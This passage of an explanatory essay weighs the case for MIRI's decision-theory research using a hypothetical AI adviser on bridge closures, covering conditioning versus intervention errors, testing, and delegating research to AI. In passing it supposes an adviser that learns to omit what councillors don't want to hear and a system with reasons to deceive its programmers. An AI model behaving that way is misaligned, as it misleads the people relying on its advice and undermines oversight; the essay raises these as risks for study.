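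Rob Bensinger of MIRI gave a broader reason in 2018, which Rice and Manheim quote. He said MIRI studied decision theory because counterfactuals and some related puzzles are "holes or anomalies" in our best understanding of good reasoning. In 2017, Soares had written that a basic understanding of counterfactual reasoning would help developers understand the first very capable systems, and so deal with many different failures. On this view, the theory is meant to make developers less confused, and it doesn't have to be built into an AI.

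A small amount of theory can make advice much safer. FutureSearch used a few sentences of plain instructions to correct a model that treated an unlikely policy as a sign of a crisis, but writing them required knowing that a question about a policy can mean two things. In 2016, Yudkowsky expected any technique that people could adapt for a safe AI to have a very simple core, perhaps three paragraphs long, and gave causal models as a comparison. Pearl's rule of replacing one line in a set of equations is about that simple, and it prevents the worst mistake about the bridge. This also supports the critics, because people already have that rule. Much of what remains unsolved concerns programs whose output an adviser can prove, and councillors aren't such programs.

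### Would anyone notice the mistakes?

According to Rice and Manheim, the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that people who can design advanced AI can also test it, and that an AI clever enough to cause a catastrophe would understand the nuances of what people asked. A capable model could probably explain the difference between conditioning and intervention if a councillor asked. But a council that doesn't know about the difference has no reason to ask, and a model that can explain the distinction may still fail to apply it.

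Pinker's point about testing is easier to examine. Suppose an AI treats closures as news, so it tells every council to expect an 8.4% chance of failure if it closes its bridge and 3.0% if it doesn't. Councils that take this advice leave their bridges open. The others close 90% of weak bridges and 5% of sound ones, as before. After ten years, the records for 1,000 bridges show the following failure rates:

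| Councils that take the advice | Open bridges | Closed bridges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.0% | 8.4% |
| One in ten, at random | 3.8% | 8.4% |
| All | 9.6% | No closures |

When one council in ten takes the advice, the records still seem to support it. Closed bridges fail more than twice as often as open ones, so an adviser that retrains on these records will keep recommending the same thing. But among the councils that took the advice, 9.6% of bridges failed, over three times the forecast. Anyone who kept separate figures for those councils would see that something was wrong. If every council takes the advice, the mistake shows up in the overall figures, but only after 96 failures instead of the usual 42.

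Faulty suppositions are therefore hard to notice in a routine accuracy check, but much easier in a well-chosen one. People can choose the right check only if they know how the method tends to fail, which is part of what the theorists hope to explain. They also have to be willing to wait, since these figures took ten years to collect.

Other mistakes vary in how easy they are to spot. No council would believe that closing its bridge would make the river run dry. But an adviser that used Fallenstein's definition by proof could report that the ferry wouldn't be running on the night of the closure, which sounds plausible. A human consultant with a bad method misleads a few clients, and the next consultant may contradict the advice. A second opinion is less likely to help if thousands of councils ask the same AI, or several AIs that learned from the same text.

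### Would a theory apply to real systems?

Rice and Manheim find four different cases for MIRI's programme, which goes by the name "highly reliable agent designs". They make different promises about an adviser:

| Case for the research | What it claims | What an adviser's developers would gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incidental utility | The research improves our understanding of some relevant topics | A list of mistakes to test for |
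| Deconfusion | People must become less confused about reasoning, with or without an exact theory | A better idea of what a question leaves open |
| Precise specification | An exact theory would let people build at least one system they understand | One trustworthy adviser |
| Prediction | An exact theory would let people predict roughly what any such system will do | A way to judge any adviser on the market |

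Every case for this research, except the case from incidental utility, includes the claim that nobody can make smarter-than-human AI safe without it. The case from incidental utility includes no comparison with other research.

Precise specification requires only that a well-understood system be possible, while prediction has to cover every system, including ones nobody designed to be understood. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who argued for prediction, although John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, is working towards it. A council needs something closer to prediction because it has to use whatever advisers companies sell.

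Daniel Dewey, a programme officer at the funder Open Philanthropy, doubted in 2017 that such theories would apply to real systems. One reason was that Solomonoff induction and AIXI, two mathematical ideals that closely resemble MIRI's goal, did not seem to have been applicable to real AI systems. Solomonoff induction predicts data by considering every environment that a computer could simulate and favouring the simpler ones, and AIXI extends this to an agent that also acts. Dewey also thought that such descriptions might be too demanding for any practical system to use.

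Rohin Shah, also an AI safety researcher, worries about the number of steps between theory and practice. In Rice and Manheim's terms, people can build further theories on a precise theory, as they do in physics, while an imprecise one is more like a locally useful analogy. Shah expects MIRI's theories to remain imprecise. For an adviser, the steps might go from a definition of "what would happen" to an ideal reasoner that uses it, then to a training method that approximates that reasoner, and then to the finished model's answers. If each of these three steps independently had a 70% chance of working, the chance of all three working would be only 34%.

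MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) mentioned that Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, and MIRI were pursuing different research directions. Christiano suspected that the details of good reasoning are messy, and Rice and Manheim infer from this that he, too, would reject a precise theory.

These doubts look stronger now than when they were first raised. The AI advisers people use are language models, which nobody derived from a theory of ideal decisions. The proof-based definitions are also far from practical use. Fallenstein's definition gives an error for nearly every action that an ordinary program doesn't take, and *Third-person counterfactuals* suggests that a version for the real world would have to use more of the world's complicated structure.

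However, someone can doubt that an exact theory exists and still want the research. Demski said in 2018 that there was no true decision theory "out there in the world". He worked on these problems anyway because AI safety seemed fairly hopeless while people were so confused about reasoning. Shah replies that an imprecise theory wouldn't be enough to help. Richard Ngo, another critic, replies that other kinds of AI safety research also reduce confusion and may do it better.

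The case from incidental utility seems to fit advisers best. Wei Dai has argued that decision theory helps people understand failures caused by flawed decision procedures. Developers can already test whether a model blames a car ban for a fuel shortage, or ignores the other three towns on the river, without a finished theory. But Wei Dai has also argued that research on decision theory could speed up progress in AI and leave less time to make it safe. Rice and Manheim report that this was one reason Wei Dai stopped working on decision theory.

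MIRI has since changed its strategy. *MIRI’s communications strategy, with the public and with us* describes MIRI's leaders as about 99% sure of disaster and as trying to stop research on human-level AI, though they expect to fail. According to the post, long-standing researchers such as Shah and Christiano consider disaster much less likely. The change fits the original argument, because someone who believes that the theory must come first and won't arrive in time has a reason to delay the AI. Soares and Fallenstein had already discussed the possibility that people would need reliable decision-making programs before anyone had formalised good decisions.

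### Leaving the problem to the AI

A capable AI might work out for itself a better way to reason about counterfactuals. Soares and Fallenstein say that early smarter-than-human systems could do part of the research needed for later ones, if people can trust their work enough. But they chose the research topics in their agenda partly because they thought these would be hard to delegate safely.

They contrast these topics with computer vision. An AI engineer with poor vision could still do good work on computer vision, and almost any AI has a reason to see better, whatever its goals. People can also test a vision system by showing it pictures. They can't test a method of supposing in the same way, because nobody can observe the worlds that didn't happen.

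Their main answer is that delegating a crucial task is risky before people understand exactly what the task is. Probability theory includes an ideal rule for revising beliefs given new evidence, so people could ask an AI to find increasingly efficient approximations to it. Before probability theory, they could only have asked for "good ways to revise how confident you are about claims", and they would have had little idea whether the AI had understood them.

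A council that asks its adviser to get better at saying what would happen is in a similar position. If the adviser aims for accuracy, it will study closed bridges more closely and become very sure of the 8.4%. If it looks for answers it can prove, it may adopt a definition like Fallenstein's and prove that closing the bridge would cut off the town. If it looks for answers that councillors accept, it may learn to leave out whatever they don't want to hear. More intelligence would make the adviser better at each of these tasks but would not help it choose the right one.

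The adviser would also have to use its present method to judge a new one. Suppose most earlier advisers changed their methods just after a serious failure. An adviser that conditions on the change would associate it with failure, and might recommend keeping the old method.

People could still have an AI search for more counterexamples like Eisenstat's and follow each argument line by line. They would have to judge that the answer in a given case was wrong, but researchers did that in the ferry case without a general theory. Choosing a replacement definition is riskier to delegate, because people would be relying on the AI's judgment instead of checking it. Soares and Fallenstein add that no problem is safe to delegate to a highly intelligent system that has reasons to deceive its programmers.

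### An adviser that takes no actions

The share-trading AI can lose $100 million before anyone looks at its reasoning. An adviser can't close a bridge by itself, so a mistaken forecast does harm mainly when someone believes it. The council can reject an absurd answer, consult an engineer, or first close the bridge for a weekend as a trial. These are advantages over an AI that acts, but they give little protection against figures like 8.4% and 3.0%, which look like the results of an ordinary study.

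In many cases, an adviser also avoids the hardest technical problem. Because the question is about the council, the adviser doesn't have to suppose that its own code returns something it doesn't return. The problem recurs if the adviser chooses its answers for their effects, as a forecaster can when a forecast of a bank run helps to cause one. It then has to suppose different actions of its own, to work out what would follow from each answer it might give.

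Even an adviser with no such aim has to choose which effects to mention. Closing the bridge would affect the traffic, the bakery at its north end, the swans under its arches and thousands of other things, and nobody would read a complete list. The adviser therefore needs some idea of what the council cares about. An adviser who misjudges this could leave out the one effect that would have changed the vote.

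Limiting the adviser to predictions doesn't remove the need for suppositions either. The bus company's response depends on what its managers think would happen if they kept the old route, so the adviser has to model how they reason about that, including their mistakes. It has to avoid those mistakes when it judges whether closing the bridge is a good idea. Learning to imitate people's reasoning therefore helps it predict the managers' response but could mislead it about the closure.

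Some safety designs themselves rely on a counterfactual. *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow?* begins with an AI whose goal is the reward it would have got if things had been different, and Armstrong points out that designers have to specify how they would have been different. The counterfactual oracle avoids this difficulty because some of its answers are erased at random, so the situation it has to suppose, in which nobody reads its answer, sometimes really happens.

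The council can also depend less on the adviser's method by asking only how likely the piers are to be weak, and how often weak and sound bridges fail after a repair, then working out the 2.8% itself. An engineer can check each figure, and anyone can see and challenge the assumption that a vote to close the bridge doesn't change the condition of its piers. The adviser still has to make some suppositions, because a failure rate after repair is a claim about what a repair would do. This approach suits a bridge repair much better than a ban on cars, where the result depends on how thousands of people respond to the ban and to one another.
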